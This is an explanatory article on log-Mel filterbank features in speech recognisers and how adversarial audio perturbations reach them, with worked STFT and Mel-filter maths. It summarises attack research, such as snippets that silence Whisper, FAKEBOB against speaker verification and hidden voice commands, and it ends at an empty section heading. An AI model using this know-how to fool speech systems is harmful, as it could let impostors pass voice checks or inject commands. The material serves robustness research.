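# Log-Mel filterbank features and adversarial perturbations in audio

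## What log-Mel features and adversarial perturbations are

Log-Mel features are a numerical description of sound that most speech recognisers take as input instead of the recording itself. A recording is a waveform, a long list of numbers that tracks the air pressure at the microphone. A fixed computation turns this list into a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Each cell gives the energy of one frequency band at one moment, on a logarithmic scale. Engineers also call the grid a log-Mel spectrogram or log-Mel filterbank features. The neural network that produces the transcript receives only this grid.

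An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a model gives a wrong output. Shah and Raj (2024), in *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, describe such perturbations as slight distortions that people cannot perceive but that alter a network's output. For example, an attacker might perturb a recording of a question about the weather so that a listener still hears the question but the recogniser transcribes a payment order. The attacker usually alters the waveform, while the network receives the log-Mel grid computed from it, so the perturbation has to survive every step of that computation. Researchers disagree about how much those steps hinder or help the attacker.

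### From sound to grid

In the first step, sampling, a converter measures the pressure 16,000 times a second and stores each measurement as a number between −1 and 1. At that rate, a recording can hold frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, half the sampling rate.

Framing then divides the samples into short overlapping stretches. Speech changes constantly, but it changes little within a 25-millisecond frame, so each frame can be described by the frequencies it contains. Windowing multiplies each frame by a taper, here the Hann window, a smooth hump that falls to zero at both ends. Without the taper, the frame's abrupt edges would introduce frequencies that are not in the sound.

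The Fourier transform rewrites the frame as a sum of pure tones. For each tone, or frequency bin, it gives a complex number that encodes the tone's strength and phase (where the tone is in its cycle). Applying the transform to each frame in turn is called the short-time Fourier transform (STFT). Taking the squared magnitude of each complex number keeps the energy and drops the phase.

Mel filtering computes weighted sums of the energies in neighbouring frequency bins, using triangular weights. The triangles are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones to mimic human hearing, which distinguishes low pitches more finely. The last step is to take the logarithm of each sum, so that doubling the energy raises a cell's value by the same amount whether the sound is quiet or loud.

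Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026), in *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR*, give this sequence as the front end (the computation before the network) of Whisper, a speech recogniser OpenAI released in 2022. They add that the software raises any band energy below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. Afterwards, it raises every cell more than 80 decibels below the recording's loudest cell (a factor of 100 million in energy) to that limit, and rescales the result to roughly −1 to 1.

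The worked numbers from here on use Whisper's original settings. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Whisper, gives the sampling rate, the number of Mel bands, and the window and hop in milliseconds. The documentation page for Keras' *Whisper audio converter* gives the length of the transform and the hop in samples.

| Setting | Value | What follows from it |
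|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate | 16,000 samples per second | frequencies up to 8,000 Hz |
| Window | Hann, 400 samples | frames of 25 ms |
| Hop | 160 samples | a new frame every 10 ms |
| Fourier transform | 400 points | 201 bins, 40 Hz apart |
| Mel filters | 80 | 80 cells per frame |

A second of audio thus goes from 16,000 samples to about 8,000 cells, and Whisper's 30-second input goes from 480,000 samples to 240,000 cells. Each sample falls into two or three frames because the window is longer than the hop.

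Other systems use the same steps with different settings. Chen (2022), in *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, uses the same window and hop with a 512-point transform, and Whisper's later large-v3 model uses 128 Mel bands, according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026). Many older recognisers use Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which are computed by applying the discrete cosine transform to the log-Mel values.

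### Why recognisers use this input, and which ones do

Researchers use log-Mel features partly because the Mel filters reduce each frame from 201 values to 80. The logarithm narrows the wide range between quiet and loud sounds and roughly follows how people perceive loudness, as Ahadzi and colleagues note. Spectrograms can also be treated as images, which let researchers adapt network designs from computer vision to sound, as Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*.

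Log-Mel features do not always give the most accurate speech recognition. Shah and Raj trained one recogniser design on several kinds of input and compared the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. On clean audiobook recordings, without a separate language model, WER was 5.25% with log-Mel features and 4.66% with a logarithmic spectrogram that had no Mel filters. Ahadzi and colleagues replaced the log-Mel front end of a small Whisper model with one that tracks the loudness contour of each band, retrained the model on children's speech, and reduced WER from 13.16% to 11.08%. These gains are modest and come from particular settings, but they make it hard to argue that recognisers use log-Mel features because nothing else works as well, and habit is probably part of the reason.

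These settings were still in use in 2026. The recogniser in *Test-Time Compute Scaling for ASR with Depth-Conditioned Looped Transformers* (2026) has 80 log-Mel bands, a 25 ms window and a 10 ms hop, as in the table. Many Conformers, a family of recognisers that combine convolution with attention, also use 80 bands, as in the standard recipes that Shah and Raj started from. The speech recogniser in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) takes 128 bands, and *Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (2026) gives its window and hop as 25 and 10 ms.

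Audio-language models attach an audio encoder to a text model so that a user can ask questions about a sound. Most inherit the same input along with the encoder. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) lists Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 as models that use Whisper's encoder, and the model in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) uses an encoder with the architecture of Whisper large-v3. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that was trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio but also takes filterbank features as input.

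Some audio models don't use log-Mel features. Moshi, a spoken-dialogue model, works from the output of a neural audio codec, a learned compression of the waveform. According to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 12B drops the audio encoder altogether, cuts the waveform into chunks of 640 samples (40 ms), and projects each chunk directly into the language model's input space. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) describes that projection as linear, so the model applies no Fourier transform, Mel filters or logarithm to its audio input. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) examines a separate speech encoder in the Gemma 4 family that does start from log-Mel features.

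### Attacks, access and budgets

An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong output, while a targeted attack tries to cause a particular one, such as a sentence the attacker chose or the acceptance of an impostor's voice. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) study a targeted attack meant to produce an empty transcript. They place a snippet of 0.64 seconds or less before a recording so that Whisper emits its end-of-transcript marker immediately.

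Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute its gradient, which is how fast and in which direction the output would move if each input value changed slightly. The attacker uses the gradient to adjust the input a little, then repeats the process. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access. FAKEBOB, a black-box attack on speaker verification (software that decides whether a voice belongs to the claimed person), needs only the score that the system returns for each recording. It estimates the gradient from many of these scores. Chen, citing FAKEBOB's designers, puts its targeted success rate at 99%.

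An attacker can also target a closed model by crafting the attack on an open one, but such attacks often don't transfer. One of Wong and Shen's snippets, trained on Whisper's small English model, silenced that model on 94.8% of test recordings but the tiny English model on none. These results come from two of the smallest Whisper models, mostly from single runs.

Travers and colleagues distinguish four points where a perturbation can enter: the sound in the air, the digital recording, the intermediate features and the final input to the network. An attacker could reach the features directly if, for instance, a phone computed them and sent them to a server that ran the network. Attacks on the digital waveform, such as FAKEBOB, do not need that kind of access.

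Every attack also has a perturbation budget, which is the maximum size of the perturbation. Size is often measured by peak amplitude, the most that any single sample changes. In Chen's example, FAKEBOB ran with a limit of 0.002, on a scale where a full-strength signal reaches 1. For the silencing snippet, Raina and colleagues recommended 0.02 in 2024, and Wong and Shen later found that about 0.005 was still enough against the small models.

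The other measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the original recording with that of the perturbation, in decibels. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. The SNR is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the amplitude ratio, so a perturbation with a tenth of the amplitude of the speech gives an SNR of 20 log₁₀(10) = 20 dB.

A single figure for a whole recording can mislead, though. In a stretch of Chen's example where someone is speaking, the waveform swings as far as −0.27, which is 135 times the limit of 0.002, or about 43 dB above it. In a pause of the same recording the original never reaches 0.0008. There a perturbation at its limit is at least 2.5 times as large as the sound it is supposed to hide in, and the ratio drops to −8 dB or lower. (These are ratios of peaks; SNR proper uses the energy of the complete signals, but the contrast would be similar.)

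Neither measure shows whether a person will notice the perturbation. Travers and colleagues argue that nobody can verify imperceptibility in general, because it varies with the listener's training, the equipment, the volume and the background noise. They propose a weaker standard called plausibility, under which a listener who is listening for tampering should still believe that the recording could have come from an ordinary source.

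Researchers mostly use WER to measure the success of attacks on a recogniser. A successful untargeted attack produces a high WER when the output is compared with the words actually spoken, while a successful targeted attack produces a low WER when the output is compared with the attacker's phrase. WER can exceed 100%, since added words count as errors. It also counts harmless differences of style. Radford and colleagues saw it fall by up to half on some datasets after they standardised the text, often because of details such as the spacing of contractions. A WER under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the same model's WER on clean recordings, scored in the same way.

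### The claim in five premises

The claim that log-Mel features make these attacks easier combines several statements, and they need different evidence.

1. A small change in the waveform reaches many cells of the grid. Frames overlap, and within a frame the Fourier transform lets each sample contribute to every frequency bin.
2. Mel filtering keeps changes that a listener misses. The filters imitate how finely the ear separates pitches; they do not imitate masking, the effect by which a loud tone hides a quieter neighbour.
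3. The logarithm enlarges changes in quiet cells. It responds to ratios, and a tiny addition to a nearly silent band can multiply the energy there many times over.
4. An attacker can steer the features from the waveform. Knowing which grid would fool the network is of little use unless some small change to the waveform produces it.
5. Other inputs do better under the same attack.

The argument depends heavily on the comparison with other inputs. The first four premises could all be true and log-Mel features could still be no worse than the alternatives, if networks with other inputs had equally large weaknesses.

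The most direct evidence of a difference comes from Shah and Raj, who ran one targeted attack against Conformers with different input features. The attack left an SNR of 21.3 dB against the log-Mel model and 15.0 dB against the model with a plain logarithmic spectrogram, so the attacker had to add about twice the amplitude, relative to the speech, against the latter. Both inputs begin with the STFT and end with a logarithm, so the gap, if real, suggests that the Mel filters are responsible but doesn't show what effect the logarithm has. The gap is in serious doubt because the attack takes so much computation that they used only ten utterances, and because it was less successful against the log-Mel model. The output differed from the attacker's phrase by a WER of 6.62% for log-Mel features and 3.68% for the plain spectrogram.

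A perturbation must be present in the log-Mel grid to reach the network, so anyone who inspects the grid can look for it. Travers and colleagues observe that a defender can look for inconsistencies at each stage of the computation and need not rely on listening. In Chen's analysis, FAKEBOB's perturbations resemble white noise and spread evenly over time and frequency, whereas natural recordings have little energy at high frequencies and very little in the pauses. In his example, the attacked recording's Mel spectrogram has a visibly brighter background than the original's, although he judges that people cannot tell the two waveforms apart.

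## How framing, windowing and the Fourier transform spread a small change

Framing, windowing and the Fourier transform consist of fixed multiplications and additions, so we can calculate exactly how far a small change in the waveform spreads. The spread depends heavily on the shape of the change. A one-sample click reaches all 201 frequency bins of a frame but barely alters any of them. A steady tone with the same peak can reach as few as three bins, and it alters the middle one at least a hundred times as much.

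### The formula and its linearity

With Whisper's original settings, the STFT of a waveform x is

X(m, k) = Σ w(n) · x(n + 160m) · e^(−2πikn/400), summed over n = 0, 1, …, 399.

Here m is the frame number, k is the frequency bin (from 0 to 200, with bin k at 40 × k Hz), and w(n) = 0.5 − 0.5 cos(2πn/400) is the Hann window. The last factor is a complex number of length 1 that turns like a clock hand, making k full turns over the frame. An oscillation in the sound that also repeats k times per frame stays in step with the hand, so the products add up to a large number. Other oscillations drift in and out of step, and their products mostly cancel.

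The window's weights add up to 200, and their squares add up to 150. Most of the numbers calculated below follow from these two sums.

The formula only multiplies samples by fixed numbers and adds the results, so it is linear. If d is the perturbation and D its STFT, the STFT of x + d is X + D for any speech x. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used this linearity in *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They wanted a perturbation that makes a verification system accept an impostor's voice while a separate recogniser still transcribes the impostor's words correctly. They could protect the transcript by penalising the average magnitude of D, without reference to any particular sentence, because the clean and attacked STFTs differ only by D.

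In the digital tests with an impostor and a target of the same gender, the penalty cut the recogniser's WER from 32.33% to 19.43%, compared with 12.95% on clean speech, and the attack still succeeded about 98% of the time. The WER fell because the penalty made the perturbation quieter, raising the SNR from 16.90 to 23.66 dB.

### One altered sample and one steady tone

Suppose an attacker adds a small amount ε to a single sample. In a frame where that sample sits at position p, the sum for D has only one nonzero term, with magnitude ε · w(p). The bin number k affects only the term's angle, so the magnitude is the same in all 201 bins.

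Half of all samples fall in three frames and the other half in two. A sample at the exact centre of one frame has a weight of 1 there and about 0.095 in each of the two neighbouring frames. A sample halfway between two frame centres has a weight of about 0.65 in both. Changing one sample therefore changes 603 complex values if it falls in three frames, or 402 if it falls in two, which is the first premise taken literally.

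Suppose the attacker adds a steady tone of amplitude a at 1,000 Hz. This tone completes exactly 25 cycles per frame, so it sits at the centre of bin 25. A real tone is the sum of two opposite rotations, each with half the amplitude. One of them keeps in step with the clock hand, and the window weights add up to 200, so the magnitude in bin 25 is (a/2) · 200 = 100a. The Hann window contains a cosine that completes one cycle per frame, which shifts part of the tone up and down by one bin and puts 50a in each of bins 24 and 26. All other bins get zero. The same three bins change in every frame while the tone lasts.

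Chen works out a case between these extremes. He models FAKEBOB's noise-like perturbation as a series of independent random numbers with standard deviation σ. When he squares the sum for one bin, the products of different samples average to zero, so the expected squared magnitude is σ² times the sum of the squared window weights, or about 150σ² in every bin. (His transform has 512 points instead of 400, but the window is the same and the transform length doesn't affect the result.) With the perturbation's peak limited to 0.002, he measured an average σ of about 0.00155, more than three-quarters of that limit, even in the frames of the attacked recordings with the least high-frequency energy.

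| Perturbation with a peak of 0.002 | Bins it reaches in a frame | Magnitude it adds |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, at the frame's centre | all 201 | 0.002 in each |
| Noise with Chen's measured σ | all 201 | about 0.019 in each |
| Steady tone at a bin centre | 3 | 0.2 in one, 0.1 in two |

A speech component with an amplitude of 0.1 has a magnitude of 10 at its bin centre. The click in the first row reaches every bin, but its magnitude is negligible by comparison.

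### Tones between bins

Few real tones complete a whole number of cycles in 25 ms. A tone at 1,020 Hz completes 25.5, so the frame cuts it off mid-cycle. The Fourier transform treats the frame as one period of an endlessly repeating signal, and without a taper, that signal jumps where the end of one repetition meets the start of the next. A jump contains energy at all frequencies, so some of the tone's energy appears in distant bins, an effect engineers call leakage.

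Without a taper, a tone of amplitude a that falls halfway between two bins adds about 127a to each of those bins, 42a to the next bin out on each side, and 6a to bins ten and a half bins away. With the Hann window, which removes the jump at the frame edges, the figures are 85a, 17a and 0.03a.

Textbooks describe the same effect through the window's own spectrum, which has a central peak and a series of smaller side lobes. For a frame with no taper, the first side lobe is 13 dB below the peak, and later ones fall by about 6 dB each time the distance in frequency doubles (DSPRelated, *Spectrum Analysis Windows*). For the Hann window, the first side lobe is 31.5 dB below the peak, and later ones fall by about 18 dB per doubling (DSPRelated, *Hann Hanning Raised Cosine*). The Hann window's central peak is also twice as wide, so even a perfectly centred tone occupies three bins instead of one.

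The taper therefore limits how far a narrow perturbation spreads. It also limits how far the speech spreads, which can help the attacker because a small perturbation is less likely to be masked in bins where the speech is quiet. Suppose a speech component with an amplitude of 0.1 lies halfway between two bins, and a perturbing tone with an amplitude of 0.002 is centred on a bin 420 Hz away. Without a taper, the speech leaks about 0.6 into the attacker's bin, more than the 0.4 that the perturbation adds. With the Hann window, the speech leaks less than 0.003 and the perturbation adds 0.2, about 70 times as much. Real speech changes pitch and loudness within a frame, so it leaks more than this.

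### Spreading does not create energy

A perturbation that reaches hundreds of cells may sound as if the transform had amplified it. Parseval's theorem, a standard result about the Fourier transform, rules this out. For each frame,

Σ |D(m, k)|² = 400 · Σ w(n)² · d(n + 160m)²,

where the left side runs over all 400 bins of the full transform, including the mirror-image half that the front end leaves out. The factor 400 is only a matter of units. Apart from it, the energy in the bins equals the energy of the windowed samples, however the perturbation distributes it.

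For the steady tone, the spectrum and the windowed samples give the same energy. The squared magnitudes of its three bins add up to (100² + 50² + 50²)a² = 15,000a². The mirror half of the spectrum doubles this to 30,000a², and dividing by 400 gives 75a². In the time domain, the tone's average squared value is a²/2 and the squared window weights add up to 150, so their product is also 75a².

Overlapping frames count each sample more than once, but the window's taper compensates. The squared weights of one window add up to 150, and a new window starts every 160 samples, so on average a sample's energy enters the grid with a total weight of 150/160 = 0.9375. The weight varies with position, from about 0.86 for a sample halfway between two frame centres to about 1.02 for one exactly on a centre. This difference is only 0.75 dB, so an attacker gains very little by timing a click well.

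Whisper's frames overlap by 60%, and a shorter hop would remove even this variation. *A linearized approach to radial velocity extraction* (2023), an astronomy paper that applies the STFT to spectra of starlight, uses a Hann window with 75% overlap so that the transform conserves energy up to a known constant.

With a fixed amount of energy, an attacker can therefore change a few bins a lot or many bins a little. A tone of amplitude a puts 100a into its main bin, while white noise of the same energy puts only about 8.7a into each bin. The first premise is true for the noise, but mostly in the sense that every bin receives a little of the perturbation. It is equally true of the plain logarithmic spectrogram in Shah and Raj's comparison, so it cannot explain any gap between that input and log-Mel features.

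### Why phase decides what a perturbation does

The next step of the front end takes the squared magnitude, and this step is not linear:

|X + D|² = |X|² + 2|X||D| cos θ + |D|².

The angle θ is the phase difference between the perturbation and the speech in that cell. The middle term, called the cross term, is often written as 2 Re(X̄D), where X̄ is the complex conjugate of X. If r is the ratio of |D| to |X|, the perturbation multiplies the cell's energy by 1 + 2r cos θ + r².

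| r | Opposite phase | Quarter-cycle apart | Same phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.0001 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 2.25 | 7.25 | 12.25 |

When D is small, the cross term accounts for nearly all of the change in energy, because it shrinks in proportion to r while the last term shrinks with r². At r = 0.01, the cross term can raise or lower the energy by up to 2%, while the perturbation's own energy adds only 0.01%. If the phases are a quarter-cycle apart, the cross term is zero and the cell's energy barely changes.

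Parseval's theorem limits the size of D, but a perturbation with 1% of a cell's energy can still remove 19% of that energy or add 21%. Raising a recording's amplitude by 10%, for example, adds a faint copy of the speech, at an SNR of 20 dB and in phase with it everywhere, so every cell of the spectrogram gains 21%. This is harmless, and a recogniser that changed its transcript because of it would be useless in practice. A perturbation that changes every cell, even with the best possible phase, is not an attack unless the network is sensitive to the pattern of changes.

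A perturbation whose phase is unrelated to that of the speech loses most of its effect, because the cross term raises some cells and lowers others, averaging out to zero. A steady tone has the same problem over time. If the speech has a component at 1,000 Hz and the attacker adds a tone at 1,010 Hz, their phase difference advances by a tenth of a cycle per frame, so the tone lowers a cell five frames after raising it. To push a cell the same way throughout, the attacker has to follow the phase of the speech. In a white-box attack on a known recording, the gradient provides this information, because the rate at which |X|² responds to each part of D depends on X, including its phase. The front end discards the phase only after the phase has determined how the energy changed.

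An attacker who plays a perturbation into the room while someone talks cannot align its phases with those of the speech, because nobody knows in advance exactly when each sound will arrive. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem. Even their digital attack, which had to work for any sentence, had a peak limit of 0.03, fifteen times the 0.002 that Chen used for FAKEBOB. The two attacks also had different targets and goals, so the gap is consistent with the phase argument but does not prove it.

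Their experiment in a meeting room gives better evidence that reach alone is not enough. A laptop played either the perturbation or Gaussian noise with the same peak while a volunteer read sentences aloud. In the tests between two male volunteers, the verification system, which took a Mel spectrogram as input, accepted the impostor every time with the perturbation and never with the noise. Yet the noise damaged the transcript more, with a WER of 17.77% against 14.97% for the perturbation and 11.42% with nothing playing. The experiment was tiny, but a difference between 100% and 0% is hard to attribute to chance.

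In a pause, the perturbation can be larger than the sound. In the pause of Chen's example recording, the perturbation's limit is at least 2.5 times the sound's peak. If both were pure tones at the same frequency, r would be at least 2.5, as in the last row of the table. The perturbation's own energy would then dominate, and the cell's value would rise whatever the phase.

### Cells that cannot move alone

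Overlap also constrains attackers, which is the main objection to the view that the first premise favours them. Each frame shares its first 240 samples with the previous frame and its last 240 with the next, so these two neighbours together cover the whole frame. Except at the ends of a recording, an attacker therefore cannot change one frame of the spectrogram without changing another.

An attacker can concentrate a change on one cell, but has to accept some changes around it. Suppose the attacker wants to change the 1,000 Hz bin of a single frame, and plays a tone only during the frame's middle 160 samples. This adds about 70a to the bin in that frame and about 15a in each of the two neighbouring frames. The burst also spreads further in frequency than a steady tone would. It adds about 21a two bins away, where a steady tone adds nothing.

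*Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio* (Marafioti, Holighaus and Majdak, 2021) calls a grid of complex numbers consistent if it is the STFT of some real waveform, and inconsistent otherwise. To be consistent, a grid has to meet two linear conditions.

The first is conjugate symmetry. Waveform samples are real numbers, so in the full transform the value at bin 400 − k must have the same magnitude as the value at bin k and the opposite phase. This is why front ends can drop the upper bins. *Enhancing time-frequency resolution with optimal transport and barycentric fusion of multiple spectrogram* (2026) keeps only the lower half plus one, here 201 bins, and notes that this loses no information. A change to the waveform preserves the symmetry, but Travers and colleagues found that attacks made directly on a full spectrogram break it, so a defender can check whether the symmetry holds.

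The second condition is that two neighbouring frames must give the same values for the samples they share once the transform and the window are undone. Hasegawa-Johnson (2023), in *Lecture 6*, a set of university course slides, describes symmetry as easy to satisfy and overlap as the harder constraint. Fixing the first frame determines 240 of the next frame's 400 degrees of freedom.

Few grids are consistent, because a grid holds more numbers than the waveform has samples. Each frame's 201 bins hold 400 independent real numbers, two for each of the 199 middle bins and one each for the lowest and highest, which symmetry forces to be real. A second of audio has 100 frames, so its grid holds 40,000 numbers, computed from only 16,000 samples. Marafioti and colleagues call this ratio of 2.5 the redundancy, which is the number of frequency channels divided by the hop. *Consistent ICA* (2020) describes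 the consistent grids as a subspace with as many dimensions as the waveform has samples, and the inverse STFT as discarding whatever lies outside it.

Turning an arbitrary grid into sound and analysing the sound again therefore gives a different grid, one that lies in the subspace. *Consistent independent low-rank matrix analysis for determined blind source separation* shows, in a figure with artificially damaged spectrograms of speech and music, that this round trip acts like smoothing along both time and frequency. On average, only 16,000/40,000, or 40%, of the energy of a random change to the complex grid would survive. But attackers don't choose changes at random, and one who works on the waveform never leaves the subspace. Le Roux, Ono and Sagayama (2008), in *Explicit consistency constraints for STFT spectrograms and their application to phase reconstruction*, derived the conditions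 explicitly and built a phase reconstruction method on a local approximation of them.

The restriction applies to the complex grid, which the network never receives. Taking magnitudes leaves 20,100 numbers per second, still more than the 16,000 samples, so a desired grid of magnitudes may match no valid waveform, as Hasegawa-Johnson warns. Mel filtering reduces the count to 8,000, half the number of samples, so the count alone no longer rules out an attacker changing each cell separately. A quiet perturbation may still be unable to do this, because the budget limits how far each sample can move.

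## What Mel filtering pools and discards

Mel filtering is the step that makes the grid smaller than the recording, so some changes to the waveform must disappear. According to the second premise, the changes that survive include some that a listener misses. This is true of changes hidden by louder sounds, but those also survive in spectrograms without Mel filters. Pooling also weakens random noise more than it weakens a well-designed perturbation.

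### The filters and their widths

The Mel scale numbers frequencies so that equal steps on it sound like equal steps in pitch. A common formula is

m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700),

with f in hertz. It gives 1,000 mels at 1,000 Hz and about 2,840 mels at 8,000 Hz. To place 80 filters, software divides this range into 81 equal steps of about 35 mels and converts the dividing points back to hertz. Each filter is a triangle that starts from zero at one dividing point, peaks at the next and returns to zero at the one after that. Neighbouring triangles overlap by half, so nearly every bin contributes to two cells, with weights that add up to 1.

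The width of a filter centred at f comes to about 0.062 × (f + 700) Hz.

| Centre of filter | Width | Width in 40 Hz bins |
|---|---|---|
| 22 Hz (lowest) | 45 Hz | about 1 |
| 1,000 Hz | 106 Hz | 2.6 |
| 4,000 Hz | 292 Hz | 7.3 |
| 7,734 Hz (highest) | 525 Hz | 13 |

Of the 80 filters, 28 are centred below 1,000 Hz, in the lowest eighth of the frequency range. At the lowest frequencies, the filters are closer together than the bins. The two lowest filters both draw on the 40 Hz bin alone, so the ratio of their energies is constant and the second adds no information. Exact widths depend on the software. Whisper's software uses another common version of the Mel scale, which is linear up to 1,000 Hz. Its lowest filter is about 75 Hz wide and its highest about 590 Hz.

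### What disappears

Each hop brings 160 new samples and produces 80 numbers, so over 100 hops, 16,000 samples become 8,000 numbers. For a very small perturbation, the change in the grid is approximately a linear function of the change in the waveform. A linear function from 16,000 numbers to 8,000 has at least 8,000 independent input directions that don't affect the output. On average, at least half the energy of a small random perturbation therefore has no first-order effect on the grid. This does little to help a defender, because the gradient has no component in those directions, so an attacker who follows it puts no energy into them.

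Computing log-Mel features discards phase. A plain magnitude spectrogram also omits phase, but its overlapping frames produce more magnitudes than the recording has samples, which may be enough to recover most of the phase from them. Mel filtering leaves too few values for this recovery.

The filters also hide how energy is distributed within a band. Suppose someone replaces a steady tone at 7,600 Hz with two weaker tones at 7,560 and 7,640 Hz that have the same total energy. All the bins involved lie between the peaks of the same two filters, where the weights change linearly with frequency, so the effects of moving energy up and down cancel. The two cells' energies stay the same on average and deviate by at most 17% in any frame. Yet the pair of tones beats 80 times a second, so a listener would probably hear it as rougher than the single tone.

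Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition* that this loss helps the defender. They reason that because the Mel representation was designed around speech and hearing, converting a recording to it should preserve the words better than it preserves a perturbation that does not resemble speech. This is plausible for perturbations made without regard to the filters. But if the recogniser already takes log-Mel features as input, a white-box attacker optimises the perturbation through the filters and keeps only what passes them.

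Their tests give the idea mixed support. They converted attacked recordings to Mel spectrograms and used neural networks to turn these back into sound before recognition. With one network, WER under a strong untargeted attack fell only from 87.9% to 84.2%. Another did much better, but it also takes random noise as an input, and they suggest that this randomness may have disrupted the attack.

### Different sounds with nearly the same features

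Because the features omit so much of the sound, an attacker can also change the sound drastically while barely changing the features. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) used this to make hidden voice commands, which people hear as noise but a recogniser transcribes correctly. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, this attack changes the sound a lot and leaves the transcript the same.

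One attack distorts a recorded command in ways that roughly preserve the magnitudes of its frequency components but break up the smoothness that listeners rely on. The attack requires no knowledge of the network, because the network's input hardly changes. Researchers tested it on 12 systems, seven of them proprietary, and found distorted versions of every test phrase that each system still accepted. They produced about 20,000 distorted samples that recognisers transcribed correctly. Most of the samples they played through a loudspeaker also worked.

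The evidence that people cannot understand the commands is much weaker. Abdullah and colleagues ran no formal listening study. They argued from published research on hearing that their distortions make speech unintelligible, and dismissed their own small study as anecdotal. They also selected samples by ear, choosing the worst-sounding ones that a system still accepted. A formal test would have been worthwhile, because listeners who already know the phrase are poor judges of whether a stranger would understand it.

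The experiment does not isolate the effect of the Mel filters either. Abdullah and colleagues attribute their attack's success to the Fourier transform and its magnitude, both of which are computed before Mel filtering. Of these two steps, only taking the magnitude loses information, because the Fourier transform is reversible. The attack also worked against Mozilla DeepSpeech, which they describe as having no predefined signal processing. Their results support the view that the features and the ear respond to different things, but don't show that a plain spectrogram would have been safer.

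A small change to a single sample will probably have almost no effect on the features, but a perturbation that coordinates changes across thousands of samples can alter them, as targeted attacks on speech recognisers show.

### Aligned and random changes within a band

Pooling affects coordinated and random changes differently. Suppose a filter covers K bins with equal weights, the speech has the same magnitude |X| in every bin, and a perturbation adds a component of magnitude |D| to each. The cross term changes each bin's energy by 2|X||D| cos θ, where θ is the phase difference between the speech and the perturbation in that bin.

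If the perturbation has the same phase as the speech in every bin, all the changes are positive and add up to 2K|X||D|. If the phases are random, increases and decreases partly cancel. The average of cos² θ is one half, so the typical (root-mean-square) sum is 2|X||D| · √(K/2). The aligned change is larger by a factor of

K / √(K/2) = √(2K),

which is about 1.4 for a single bin and 5.1 for 13 bins.

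The factor arises because a wide filter averages out random noise, not because it amplifies the attack. If the perturbation has a tenth of the speech's magnitude, the cross terms of an aligned perturbation raise the band's energy by 20% however many bins the filter covers. Those of a random perturbation typically change it by 14% when there is one bin and by only 4% when there are 13. A log-Mel recogniser could therefore cope well with random noise and still be vulnerable to a designed perturbation of the same loudness.

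A factor of 5 is optimistic for the attacker. Real filters are triangular, so they give the outer bins less weight, and 13 bins are equivalent to about 10. This lowers the factor to 4.4. Speech energy is also rarely spread evenly across a band, and where one component dominates, the factor is closer to the single-bin value.

Overlapping frames further limit the alignment when an attacker has to raise a frequency band in some frames and lower it soon afterwards, as imitating other words requires. Neighbouring frames share most of their samples, so sample values that produce the right phases in one frame are partly wrong for the next. Adding a faint copy of the speech in one band avoids this conflict because it aligns every phase in that band in all frames at once. However, it only makes the band louder, which is unlikely to put different words into the transcript.

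### Frequency resolution without masking

Mel filters copy the ear's frequency resolution but leave out masking, the hiding of quiet sounds by louder ones. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer explain in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021) that masking happens most easily when both sounds fall within one critical band, a frequency range that corresponds to one filter in models of the inner ear.

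*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard formula that divides the main hearing range into 24 critical bands. About 21 of them lie below 8,000 Hz. An 80-filter grid therefore has nearly four filters per critical band, enough to separate a loud sound from one it masks at a nearby frequency.

They set the loudest component of a frame to 96 dB. On that scale, their masking formula implies that an 80 dB tone at 1,000 Hz masks any tone at 1,160 Hz that is at least 20 dB weaker. A perturbation at 1,160 Hz could therefore have almost a tenth of the tone's amplitude and remain inaudible. However, 1,160 Hz belongs to Mel filters that a steady 1,000 Hz tone does not reach. If no other sound is present, their cells contain only the perturbation, so it stands out clearly. Masking is weaker towards lower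 frequencies, so at 840 Hz the perturbation would have to be about 38 dB weaker than the tone to stay inaudible.

Pizarro and colleagues consider high frequencies especially promising for attackers because critical bands are wider there. Their experiment fits this view. They attacked a small spoken-digit recogniser that took MFCCs as input, then applied a low-pass filter to remove most of the sound above 7,000 Hz, where an 80-filter grid has only three filter centres. For one network trained on filtered speech, this raised WER measured against the attacker's target digits from 11.78% to 44.32%, so the attack lost much of its effect. But the attacker had not adapted to the low-pass filter, and an adaptive attack might have succeeded using the remaining frequencies.

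Mehlman and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They compared 100 recordings before and after an untargeted attack, and the differences were concentrated in the lower Mel bands. The two experiments used different recognisers and attack goals, so both results may be correct. Together they suggest that attackers do not always favour the same frequencies, and that attacks do not need the wide filters at the top of the grid.

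### Attacks that hide behind the speech

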